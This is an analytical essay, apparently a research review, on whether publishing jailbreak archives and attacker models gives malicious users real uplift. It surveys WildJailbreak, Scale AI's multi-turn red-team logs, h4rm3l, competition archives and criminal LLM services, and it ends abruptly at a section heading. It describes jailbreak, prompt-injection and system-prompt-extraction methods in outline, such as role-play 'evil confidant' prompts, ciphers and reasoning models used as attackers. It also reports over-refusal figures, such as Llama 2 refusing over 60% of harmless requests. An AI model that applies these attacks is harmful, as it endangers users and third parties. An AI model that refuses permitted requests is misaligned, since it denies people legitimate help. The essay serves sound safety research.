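The dataset, WildJailbreak, contains 262,000 pairs of prompts and responses, but it would be a mistake to call it 262,000 jailbreaks. It has four kinds of prompt:

- plain harmful requests
- harmful requests rewritten as jailbreaks
- harmless requests that sound harmful
- harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak

The harmless prompts are there to prevent over-refusal, since a model trained only on attacks may learn to refuse anything that resembles one. JailbreakBench, which pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, illustrates the problem. Llama 2 withstood three of the four attack methods almost completely, but it also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests. Vicuna, which all four methods jailbroke most of the time, refused 9% of them.

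Jiang and colleagues added varying amounts of WildJailbreak to an ordinary training set. The more they added, the more robust the resulting models became to both plain requests and jailbreaks, with little or no loss on more than 15 tests of general ability. Training on plain requests gave some protection against jailbreaks, and vice versa, but training on both worked best. The models needed all four kinds of prompt to be safe without refusing too much. This is much stronger evidence that archives help defenders than anything in Chao and colleagues' paper, though it comes from the dataset's developers and from models of 2024.

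The Allen Institute for AI, where some of the team work, hosts the dataset openly but asks people to give their details and accept its terms before downloading. The dataset is probably the easiest of the large releases to defend, because its developers built it to teach models how to answer and so paired the harmful prompts with refusals. But nothing prevents someone who downloads it from trying the jailbreaks on an older model.

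### Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues) describes how Scale AI, a company that tests models commercially, had professional red-teamers try to extract answers to 240 harmful requests over whole conversations. Up to three people tried each request in turn, with half an hour each. They attacked four versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different defence.

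The researchers also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences and counted a success if any of the six worked. These attacks broke the defences on 8%, 10% and 68% of the requests, while people broke them on 52%, 75% and 88%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since people could spread an attack over many messages and the programs had to do it in one. A successful attack took a person between 13 and 17 minutes on average.

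Scale AI published 537 successful jailbreak conversations containing 2,912 prompts. Each comes with the main tactic, the time it took and the red-teamer's comments on how they designed the attack. Such comments are unusual, and they would help beginners whether they want to attack models or defend them. Someone who reads a few dozen learns how to red-team, and that knowledge will still be useful after developers block these prompts.

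Before publishing its archive of jailbreaks, Scale AI removed every model response and much of the material on biological, chemical and computer security, and its lawyers checked the rest against US export rules. The team also told the developers of the defences about its results. There was reason for caution on biosecurity because, in a separate test, the red-teamers had recovered biosecurity knowledge from a model after an attempt to make the model unlearn it, succeeding on about half of 43 questions.

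Li and colleagues argue that what remained poses "low marginal risk" because many other hand-written jailbreaks, such as WildTeaming's, are already in circulation. But WildTeaming mined single-turn prompts, and Li and colleagues mainly found that defences that withstand single-turn attacks fail in longer conversations. If that is right, an archive of longer conversations gives people something that WildTeaming's did not. A better argument would have been that the target was weak, since few criminals need help from an 8-billion-parameter model.

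Chao and colleagues pointed to code that was already public, and Li and colleagues pointed to existing public archives. Each release makes the next one easier to justify. Each team may well be right that its own release adds little risk, but nobody seems to be responsible for the combined risk.

### h4rm3l

An archive can also store attacks as programs. *Datasheet*, by Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, documents what their Stanford team released with h4rm3l, a toolkit that writes each attack as a short program for transforming text. The release includes 15,891 of these programs, aimed at six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Each program can take any request as input, so one entry can produce a different prompt for every request.

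Most of the programs aren't much good. Only 2,656 of them, about one in six, had an estimated success rate above 40%, and the estimates rest on just five harmful requests. With one try at each, a program needs at least three successes to pass 40%. One that really works 30% of the time would manage that by luck with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.3^{k}\,0.7^{5-k}\approx 0.16$$

so some of the 2,656 are probably worse than they look, and some decent attacks among the rest were unlucky. Still, the file lists every program's score, and a user can sort by it in seconds.

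Doumbouya and colleagues strongly discourage malicious use in their ethics statement, but they released everything under the MIT licence, which does not prohibit it. They treat publication as the way to disclose the weaknesses to developers, and they describe no advance warning like the one Chao and colleagues gave. They also warn that safety filters built on these attacks could refuse legitimate requests, the problem that WildJailbreak's harmless prompts address.

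### Competition archives

Public competitions produce far more attempts than a research team could write. In Tensor Trust, an online game, players guard a pretend bank account with a prompt and try to break into other players' accounts. Toyer and colleagues (2023) published more than half a million of the players' attacks along with their defences. Schulhoff and colleagues (2023) published the prompts from HackAPrompt, a contest that collected about 600,000 of them. Players in both won by getting a model to print a set phrase or reveal a made-up secret. The prompts are real prompt injections, but almost all the responses to them are harmless.

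Later contests had people attack stronger models in pursuit of more realistic goals, and the organisers have published less. A 2025 challenge run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, drew about 1.8 million attacks on AI agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Zou and colleagues (2025) turned a selection of the strongest attacks into a benchmark.

Dziemian and colleagues (2026) were even more selective. Their competition on indirect prompt injection, where the attack sits in material that an agent reads, such as an email, drew about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which about 8,600 succeeded. For open release, they picked 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, and failed on every closed model in the competition. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full set to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States.

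This approach keeps the most dangerous attacks among people who can do something about them. It is close to the reverse of JailbreakBench's policy, under which the most effective attacks get the most prominent place on the leaderboard. The drawback is that outside researchers would learn most from the attacks that transfer, but can study only some that don't. It is unclear how long the withheld attacks need to stay private. GPT-5.6 withstood every attack in the set of 2025 competition prompts that OpenAI tried on it, so such an archive may become mostly ineffective against the newest models within a year or so, though products that still run on older models remain exposed.

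### Two releases from 2026

Two papers from 2026 protect almost opposite parts of their work. For the independent project *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained an attacker model from Llama 3.1 70B in about ten hours on a single graphics processor. The attacker held 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and succeeded in four of them. Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges that this sample is far too small to rank the three models.

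Owiredu-Ashley withholds the prompts that worked, arguing that their exact wording could help malicious users and would add little for research. Researchers who want to replicate the work can ask for the prompts. Owiredu-Ashley also keeps two of the five harmful goals secret, but verified safety researchers can get summaries of them. None of the three companies got advance notice, because the attacks framed requests in ways that were already well known.

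These reasons conflict. If the wording matters enough to withhold, the companies would presumably have liked to see the four prompts, which would have been easy to send. If it doesn't matter, there is little reason for secrecy. A bigger problem is that Owiredu-Ashley withholds the prompts, the least valuable part of the project, but announces the release of the attacker model. Three of the four successes came on the first message, with full marks from all three judges, so a person with the attacker could probably produce something similar in an evening.

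The attacker's training data came partly from the lists of harmful requests in JailbreakBench and two other public benchmarks. It apparently didn't include the stored jailbreaks, but a team could just as well use those. Li and colleagues suggest that researchers train automated attackers on Scale AI's conversations. An archive whose prompts no longer work may still be good training material for an attacker model.

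Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sent the findings of *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026. The disclosure process was still going on when they submitted the paper, but they had already put a library of attack templates in the paper's online repository. They replaced the harmful request in each template with a placeholder and encrypted the models' responses, with a password for the reviewers.

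Replacing the harmful requests in jailbreak templates with placeholders does little to prevent misuse, because a malicious user already has a request and the wording around it gets past the refusals. Encrypting the responses makes more sense. Wang and colleagues fairly say that defenders need to see the patterns in order to fix them, but the four companies were best placed to do that and already had the findings. Waiting for the companies to reply would have taken the researchers some time but had few other drawbacks.

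### Stored responses

A jailbreak prompt is useful to an attacker only while it still works on some model, so it loses value as developers retrain their models. A harmful response is what the attacker wanted the prompt to produce. Anyone who finds it can read it without a model, and no developer can patch it. Correct instructions for something dangerous also stay correct, and how dangerous they are depends on how capable the model was when it wrote them.

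Not every stored response is a hazard. JailbreakBench keeps its responses, but by default it cuts them off at 150 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which is too short for detailed instructions. The h4rm3l release has 33,900 responses, from running 113 attacks on 50 requests against six models, so many of them must repeat the same few answers. Some responses may also be wrong, because a judge checks whether a response supplies what the request asked for, and a confident recipe that wouldn't work can pass. This was probably common with the models of 2024. Storing complete answers about malware or pathogens from a leading 2026 model would carry more risk.

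If responses are deleted, readers have to trust the judge that rated them. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 examples. The best judge agreed with the experts 91% of the time, while a simple check for refusal phrases agreed 56% of the time. Since 300 examples were enough to measure the judges, a small, carefully vetted sample of responses may be enough for an audit. Tensor Trust and HackAPrompt avoided the need to delete responses by choosing harmless goals, which suits tests of prompt injection better than tests of whether a model will explain how to make a weapon.

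Deleting the model's responses from a conversation may not remove all the sensitive content, because users sometimes repeat a harmful statement and ask the model to expand on it. Scale AI dropped some conversations altogether for this reason.

### The archives compared

| Archive | Origin of the attacks | Size | Released | Withheld or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench (2024) | Four published attack methods, plus submissions | At most 1,600 prompts at first | Prompts, responses and verdicts | Nothing; AI companies saw it first |
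| WildJailbreak (2024) | Tactics from real users' chats, recombined by language models | 262,000 pairs, many of them harmless | Prompts with safe responses | Users accept terms |
| Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks | Professional red-teamers | 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations | Prompts, tactics and comments | All model responses; sensitive and export-controlled material |
| h4rm3l | Automated program search | 15,891 attack programs, 2,656 with estimated success above 40% | Toolkit, attacks and 33,900 responses | Nothing |
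| Tensor Trust (2023) | Players of an online game | Over 500,000 attacks | Attacks and defences | — |
| HackAPrompt (2023) | Contestants | About 600,000 prompts | Prompts | — |
| Gray Swan agent challenge (2025) | Contestants | About 1.8 million attempts, over 60,000 successful | A benchmark built from selected attacks | Most of the attempts |
| Dziemian and colleagues' competition (2026) | Contestants | About 272,000 attempts, some 8,600 successful | 95 attacks that failed on closed models | The rest, shared with developers and government institutes |
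| ADVERSA (2026) | A trained attacker model | 4 successful conversations out of 15 | Code, logs and attacker model, according to the paper | Attack prompts, available on request; two of five goals |
| Wang and colleagues' templates (2026) | Automated construction | A template library | Code, and templates with placeholders | Model responses, encrypted |

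## Whether release gives malicious users anything new

Teams that publish jailbreaks often argue that malicious users could have found something similar elsewhere. Scale AI pointed to other archives, and JailbreakBench's developers pointed to public code. Whether they are right depends on how good the alternatives are. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes assessing models with downloadable weights by their marginal risk, which is the extra risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible. It reviews research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and finds that most studies had not clearly made that comparison.

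### Uplift for a novice and for an expert

The same comparison works for an attacker model or a jailbreak archive. Take one person with one goal, and let $c(s)$ be what it would cost that person to reach the goal with tool $s$, counting money, time and the effort of learning any missing skills. If $S$ is the set of tools the person can already get, the marginal uplift of a new artifact $a$ is

$$U = \max\Big(0,\ \min_{s \in S} c(s) - c(a)\Big)$$

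In words, uplift is the saving over the best substitute. It is never negative, since nobody has to use the new artifact.

Suppose two people want a working jailbreak for the same chatbot, and someone has just published an archive that contains one.

| Hours needed (invented) | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Write a jailbreak by hand | 60 | 1 |
| Install and run a public toolkit | 40 | 0.5 |
| Copy a jailbreak from the new archive | 1 | 0.4 |
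| Uplift from the archive | 39 | 0.1 |

The archive saves the novice 39 hours and the expert six minutes. If the novice would have given up after ten hours, the archive also lets them succeed where they would have failed. But if the novice could get an ordinary reasoning model to write the jailbreak in two hours, the same archive saves them only one hour.

For the weights of a large attacker model, the pattern probably reverses. A novice can't run them, while an expert with servers saves the whole cost of training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. A team that calls the uplift from its release low should therefore say which users it means.

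### Attacks that are already public

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models, using the same harmful requests and automated judge throughout. On average, the attacks succeeded 79% of the time against GPT-3.5 and 75% against GPT-4o, but only 29.5% against GPT-5.1. But the average matters less to an attacker than the best attack. Six of the 30 never worked on GPT-5.1 and one worked 94% of the time, and anyone who can run all 30 can find out which ones work.

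A new archive of attacks on GPT-5.1 would add little for someone who can already run the old ones. It might still help a novice who can copy text but struggles to use a toolkit.

Newer models can be more resistant to public attacks. The ten models in this test didn't include GPT-5.6, which withstood every 2025 competition prompt that OpenAI tried on it. When public attacks mostly fail against a model, they are no good substitute for a new attack that works. But these new attacks are also the ones that developers most need to hear about, which makes it hard to decide whether to publish them.

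### Open-weight models that no longer refuse

Somebody who only wants forbidden text may not need a jailbreak. A skilled user can fine-tune a copy of an open-weight model (train it a little further) until it stops refusing. As Tse and colleagues point out, one person can do this and pass the result to many others without the original developer seeing it happen. Using such a model also doesn't require an account that someone could suspend.

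Models without safety training have been around for years. For *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) needed a model that would reliably give harmful answers, so they used Dolphin, a version of Mixtral 8x7B without its safety training. Its harmful answers were often of good quality.

Of the models Fang and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS-120B best resisted the 30 public attacks, which succeeded against it 9% of the time on average. But OpenAI released that model's weights, so a capable attacker can try to train the refusals away instead of using a jailbreak.

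When a good open-weight model is available, jailbreaking a closed model gives a malicious user only the capabilities that the open model lacks. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for the few open-weight models that "approach or match the current frontier" in areas relevant to misuse, which suggests that the difference is sometimes small. (One of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, develops open-weight models itself.) A single figure for how far open models trail in 2026 wouldn't show how much a jailbreak adds, because that depends on the task. An open model that trails by a wide margin can still write a good phishing email, but even a small lag might determine whether an attacker finds a flaw in well-defended software. People without servers also have to use smaller open models, which trail further.

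However, an uncensored model can't replace a prompt injection, because the injection has to work on somebody else's AI agent. The model can at most help write the attack.

### Ordinary reasoning models as attackers

*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested whether general-purpose models can do an attacker model's job without special training. The attackers were four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. Each attacker got written instructions and one of 70 harmful requests, then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5. Only a 5 counted as success, which required guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

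They report an overall success rate of 97.14%, which is easy to misread. It means that 68 of the 70 requests drew a top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Even if every pairing worked only 10% of the time, and the pairings were independent, the chance of at least one success on a given request would be

$$1 - 0.9^{36} \approx 0.98$$

The real pairings were neither equal nor independent, so the separate results are more useful:

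| Attacker | Requests on which it succeeded against at least one target |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% |

The targets varied even more. At least one attacker succeeded against DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of the requests and against GPT-4o on 61%, but against Claude 4 Sonnet on only two of 70. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, without an attacker conducting a conversation, even the most compliant target earned a top score only about 4% of the time.

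Qwen3 did badly partly because it kept explaining its strategy to the target, and sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had succeeded and refused to go on. Hagendorff and colleagues also found that the attackers mostly used tactics from their instructions and invented little. So the attackers' skill came partly from the instructions, and a novice without them might do worse.

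In 2025, a prompted reasoning model was a good substitute for a trained attacker against some targets but nearly useless against others. Attackers and targets have both improved since then, but GPT-Red's lead over a prompted GPT-5.5 suggests that training still helps against hard targets.

### Rebuilding an attack from its paper

Many teams publish a full description of an attack but withhold the code, presumably hoping that the work of rebuilding it will deter people. Fang and colleagues tried to automate that work. In their system, one language model reads the paper and writes a plan, a second turns the plan into a program, and a third checks the program against the plan line by line and sends back corrections. If the finished attack succeeds much less often than its paper reported, another agent makes one attempt to find the cause and fix it. Building an attack took 28.2 minutes on average.

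Across all 30 attacks, the rebuilt versions' success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. This average makes the system look more accurate than it is, because overshoots and undershoots cancel out. One attack was 20 points stronger than published and another was 16 points weaker. The average gap, ignoring sign, was 5.7 points, which is still fairly small.

The system could consult the original team's code for 22 of the 30, so those 22 don't show the effect of withholding code. It built the other eight from the text of the original papers alone. When the individual results in the paper are averaged, those eight score just under 86%, about 4.5 points below the published 90%. The 22 with code score about 2 points higher than published.

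The eight may have been easy cases. Another experiment suggests that code can matter more. Fang and colleagues picked five attacks with public code and rebuilt each one with and without that code.

| Average over five attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As published | 77.0% |
| Rebuilt from paper and code | 86.3% |
| Rebuilt from paper alone | 66.5% |

Two fairly simple attacks lost about 5 points without the code, while the most elaborate lost almost 49. The code mostly supplied details the papers had left out, such as default settings and the exact form of the prompts. The mutation prompts that Rainbow Teaming's developers withheld are details of this kind. The five attacks aren't a representative sample, because the researchers chose some of them for having shown the largest gains.

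Withholding code therefore still offers some protection against misuse of an elaborate attack, but an attack that works two-thirds of the time is good enough for anyone who can try again. The system handles text attacks that treat the target largely as a black box, and does not yet cover attacks that need the model's internals or use images. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the system could make misuse easier, and they have published its code.

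### Recipes and trained weights

All of this concerns recipes, meaning attacks that a programmer or a coding agent can write out as a procedure. Recipes are easy to rebuild, and each one makes the next easier to build. In Fang and colleagues' system, a shared library supplied an average of 82.5% of the code behind an attack, so the agents had to write only the rest.

Trained weights are different because reproducing them takes more than a training program. A coding agent might well write that program for GPT-Red from OpenAI's paper, but its user would still lack OpenAI's computing power, training scenarios and old models.

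Some attacker models take much less compute to train, though. Owiredu-Ashley trained the ADVERSA attacker in about ten hours on one graphics processor. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey whose coverage now runs into 2026, describes trained attackers with only a billion parameters that can jailbreak much larger models. Withholding small attackers like these protects far less than withholding GPT-Red does.

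A team that withholds an expensive attacker still gives away some of its skill if it publishes prompts that work where public attacks fail.

### Whether the answers are any good

A jailbreak may stop a model from refusing but still produce a useless answer. Souly and colleagues investigated a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time. In the published example, GPT-4 seemed to start explaining how to make a bomb. When they tried the method and read the full replies, they found no usable information about explosives.

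They built a benchmark, StrongREJECT, that gives credit only for useful answers. A judge model decides whether the target refused, then rates the reply from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose a reply doesn't refuse but is vague, and earns a 2 for specificity and a 3 for being convincing. These rescale to 0.25 and 0.5, so the reply scores 0.375. A judge that only looks for refusals would have called it a complete success.

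Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on 313 requests and three models of the time, and most of the jailbreaks scored poorly. But when they took the best of the 37 for each request, the average score was 0.95 on GPT-4o and slightly higher on the other two models. An attacker with a varied collection and a way to tell good answers from bad ones could therefore get what they wanted nearly every time. This makes archives a concern even if most of the jailbreaks in them are poor.

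A perfect score on StrongREJECT is weak evidence of uplift. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. This made the answers safe to publish, but a jailbreak that answers them would save such a person at most an hour.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss of quality with questions that have right answers. They made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, jailbroke them, and checked the answers. If $B$ is the model's accuracy before anyone taught it to refuse, and $J$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers after a jailbreak, then

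$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{B - J}{B}$$

A jailbreak that lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 60% has a "jailbreak tax" of one third. The most damaging attack tested cut accuracy in mathematics by 92%. Fine-tuning the refusals away reduced accuracy very little, which makes uncensored open-weight models look like even better substitutes for jailbroken ones.

PAIR, in which one language model rewrites a request until another complies, did well on StrongREJECT and very badly here. Both results may be right. Souly and colleagues' judge scores answers on how specific and convincing they are, and a wrong answer can be both. Rewriting may also damage a precise mathematical question more than a broad request for instructions. Either way, attacks written by models may produce more confident but wrong answers than their success rates suggest.

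Jailbreaks seem to reduce performance less on the best models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models using biology questions. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its performance on average. Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%, and only about 2% under the strongest known attack on Anthropic's deployed filters. Anthropic has no obvious reason to exaggerate how useful its models are once jailbroken.

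Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 and did not find that jailbreaks degraded the larger models' answers less. The two studies may disagree because they used different attacks. Of the 28 jailbreaks in the Claude study, 19 disguise the request with a cipher, and a weak model often fails because it can't decode the question, while a stronger model can. But if an attack garbles the question itself, even a stronger model may be unable to recover it.

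Zhu and colleagues also found that performance tended to drop more on tasks that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%. They warn that they studied only one family of models, that they used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, and that most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters.

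The size of the tax affects how a jailbroken closed model compares with an uncensored open one. Suppose the closed model scores 80 on some task and the open one scores 70. With a tax of 7.7%, the closed model drops to about 74 and still outperforms the open one. With a tax of 33.1%, it drops to about 54, and the attacker would do better to download the open model.

### Small gains for many people, and rare disasters

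Even a small uplift can matter if enough people get it. If $N$ malicious users each become more likely to succeed by $\Delta p$, and each success does harm $H$, the expected extra harm is

$$N \times \Delta p \times H$$

With 2,000 malicious users and an increase of half a percentage point, a release leads to ten more successful attacks. One severe case can matter just as much. Raising the chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by one in 100,000 costs one life on average. (These numbers are also invented.)

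This is a fair reply to anyone who argues only that uplift is small. It doesn't answer someone who shows that a substitute is just as good, because then $\Delta p$ is zero and so is the product. For a recipe that coding agents can rebuild in half an hour, $\Delta p$ may be close to zero for skilled users, though not for a novice who only knows how to copy and paste. The severe cases are harder to judge. They probably require long, difficult work of the kind on which jailbroken models still lose the most performance, but a tiny $\Delta p$ is hard to tell from zero and still matters if $H$ is large enough.

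Judging each release separately also misses gains that build up. Suppose each of ten successive releases cuts the remaining work by a fifth. A novice who needed 60 hours at the start needs about six and a half at the end. If that novice gives up after ten hours, the ninth release makes success possible, yet its team could truthfully say that it saved a novice only two hours.

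## What published jailbreaks and hacking tools have been used for

Most of the evidence on uplift comes from tests in which researchers play the attacker. Real malicious use is harder to observe, and two of the most detailed studies of it describe 2023, when the usual target was GPT-3.5. Computer security has a longer record, because people published tools for breaking into computers well before chatbots existed, and several teams have tried to measure the consequences.

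### Jailbreaks in online communities

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mostly on labels that users had attached.

Most people who post jailbreaks seem to do it as a casual hobby. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 posted only one. But 28 accounts kept posting them for more than 100 days, and the busiest refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts in public, apparently to avoid detection. They seem to have thought that a jailbreak loses its value once the developer can read it. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

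The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families by similarity of wording. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine jailbreaks, and a typical small family came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger families each came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days on average.

Shen and colleagues tested how well the popular jailbreaks worked by combining five prompts from each of the 11 large families with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They asked each question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 trials. On GPT-3.5, the jailbreaks succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 41% for the same questions without a jailbreak. The rate without a jailbreak was so high because the list included requests for political lobbying and legal opinions, which GPT-3.5 usually answered. For questions about illegal activity, jailbreaks raised the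 success rate from 5% to 52%. The best prompt for each type of question worked almost every time.

This shows what the prompts could do in 2023, but not what people used them for. Someone who pastes a jailbreak into ChatGPT may want malware or erotica, or may just want to see if the jailbreak works.

### Criminal services built on language models

For *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, collected between November 2022 and October 2023. They found 14 services that sold access to a language model for writing malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. They also found 198 publicly accessible projects with similar abilities on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary platforms where anyone can publish a chatbot.

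The team obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by paying. Three other sellers took the money and sent nothing. One was WormGPT, which received about $28,000 in cryptocurrency in under two months and whose other buyers also complained of receiving nothing. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much misuse a service enabled.

Four of the nine services ran on models that Lin and colleagues class as uncensored, so the sellers didn't need a jailbreak. Four others appear to have used a jailbreak on an ordinary model such as GPT-3.5. Public jailbreaks were therefore useful to criminals in 2023.

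The choice of model affected how long the four uncensored services lasted. Three depended on old OpenAI models and stopped working when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024. The fourth, FreedomGPT, used a version of Llama 2 that anyone could download, and it was still running in March.

Jailbreaks mattered more for the projects on Poe and FlowGPT, 174 of which used GPT-3.5. Lin and colleagues recovered 182 jailbreak prompts, nearly all from these projects. When a project hid its prompt, they used a published prompt injection to make the chatbot reveal its instructions. This worked on 54 of the 55 projects they tried, a small but well-documented case of a published attack helping people investigate misuse.

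The nine services weren't very good at writing exploits or phishing emails. When the researchers asked for exploits for two known software flaws, the services produced 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. In a separate test, 83 people recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of older ones written without a language model. These results reflect the models of 2023, and a similar service built on a current model would probably do much better.

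Lin and colleagues also looked for the services' output in real attacks and found none. They compared it with past malware reports, 71 real phishing emails and more than 36,000 phishing pages. But they matched the malware by its hash, a fingerprint that changes if a single character of the file changes, and a language model rarely writes the same program twice. Criminals could have used these services to write malware every day without producing a match. The comparison of phishing emails allowed for differences in wording, but 71 emails is a small sample.

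### Tracing a jailbreak to its source

Lin and colleagues found evidence of where one of the sellers may have got its jailbreak. The hidden prompt behind a service called EscapeGPT closely resembled one on JailbreakChat, a public website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. Both prompts instructed the model to play an evil confidant who had escaped its rules. Copying is the most likely explanation, although both could also descend from an earlier prompt. JailbreakChat was a public archive of jailbreaks, but it wasn't created by a safety research team.

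Neither study shows a malicious user working from an archive, attack generator or attacker model that safety researchers had released. Their timing made this unlikely, since Lin and colleagues' market data end in October 2023 and Shen and colleagues' prompts end that December. JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak came out in 2024, so we can't learn from either study whether anyone has misused those archives.

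More recent data wouldn't necessarily settle the question. A developer that catches someone using a jailbreak can see the prompt and the account, but usually not where the user found the wording. Finding the same wording in a research archive doesn't prove much either, because researchers also collect material already in use. WildTeaming took its tactics from ordinary users' chat logs, and Lin and colleagues published 182 jailbreaks they had recovered from malicious services and projects. If one of those 182 turns up in a new attack, the attacker may have taken it from the researchers' files or from the platform where they found it. Rewording a prompt also makes the match harder to spot. A lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that research releases do no harm.

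Machine-generated jailbreaks would give a clearer test of whether published jailbreaks are misused. GCG, one of the methods in JailbreakBench, produces strings of characters that nobody would type by chance. If a published string appears in a developer's logs after its release date, the user almost certainly copied it, directly or through someone else. Most of these users would probably be researchers running the benchmark, so to find misuse the developer would have to look at accounts it had already banned for other reasons. Only the developers have the logs needed for this test.

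### The dispute over published hacking tools

Computer security has had a similar argument for years. An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw in software, for example to run an intruder's commands on someone else's computer. Metasploit, the best-known toolkit, packages exploits for known flaws so that a user can pick one and run it.

Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020) describes the argument for such tools, which is that they are a resource for new researchers and help defenders probe their own systems and prepare for newly discovered techniques. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, adds that they keep professional testers up to date and bring people into an industry short of trained staff. Critics say that publication gives attackers free capabilities they would otherwise have to pay to develop. This is close to the argument about marginal uplift, but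 the critics stress the money attackers save more than the attacks they could not otherwise have carried out.

Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, complained in 2020 that there was very little evidence for either view. There was some, including evidence about timing.

### Exploit code and the attacks that follow

Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, studied 75,807 listed software flaws over six years. Only 3,164, about 4%, acquired public exploit code. Where code did appear, the median wait was two days, but some code took much longer, which raised the mean to 91 days. Defenders therefore often have little warning. The study did not measure how soon attackers used the code, or whether they used it at all.

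Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* does connect code with attacks. It covers nearly 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020, and combines records of repairs at almost 500 organisations with reports of attacks from security devices. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers had exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. From these percentages we can work out how often attackers exploited a flaw with and without public code:

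| | Share of all flaws | Share of these that attackers exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | 6.5% | 1.3 ÷ 6.5 = 20% |
| No public exploit code | 93.5% | 2.4 ÷ 93.5 ≈ 2.6% |

Flaws with public exploit code were nearly eight times as likely to be attacked as flaws without it. Yet the sensors detected no attacks on four out of five flaws with public code, and about two-thirds of the exploited flaws had no public code. Attackers evidently used published exploits selectively and often managed without them.

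The difference in the scale of attacks was larger. Among the flaws that attackers exploited, attack activity was nearly 15 times as high for those with public code, and it was spread across six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an intruder run programs remotely, the ratio was close to 30. Kenna Security attributes this to people adding published code to hacking tools and malware, which makes it easy to attack many targets at once.

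That is plausible, but exploit code can also be published after attacks begin. A flaw in very popular software attracts both criminals and researchers, so it would see more attacks and more published exploits even if neither caused the other. "Exploit code" may also include code written by attackers. Duo, a security company, reported that in the previous volume of the series, the analysts counted such code along with researchers' demonstrations. Some of the published code may therefore exist because someone was already attacking.

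Kenna Security also compared code that came out before the software maker's patch with code that came out afterwards. When the code came first, attacks ran an average of 98 days earlier. (The previous volume had put the figure at 47 days. The gap between the two curves widens over time, so a longer study finds a bigger difference.) The analysts then tested two explanations that would be good news for defenders:

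- Early code might make organisations fix the flaw sooner. In fact the average repair took 63 days when the code came first and 53 when the patch did.
- Early code might only help defenders to notice attacks that were happening anyway. But the signatures that security products use to recognise an attack tended to arrive later when the code came first.

The study concludes that releasing exploit code early helps attackers, and claims to have ruled out every other explanation. But it hasn't ruled out that attackers sometimes find a flaw first and start using it, which causes the code to appear before a patch exists. In those cases the attacks would come early whatever researchers published. A company that sells vulnerability management software commissioned the study, although an outside firm, the Cyentia Institute, did the analysis.

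Even taken at face value, the 98-day figure is much better evidence about when researchers should publish than about whether they should. It supports waiting until a patch is out, and Kenna Security recommends leaving extra time after that for people to install it.

### Which attackers reuse published tools

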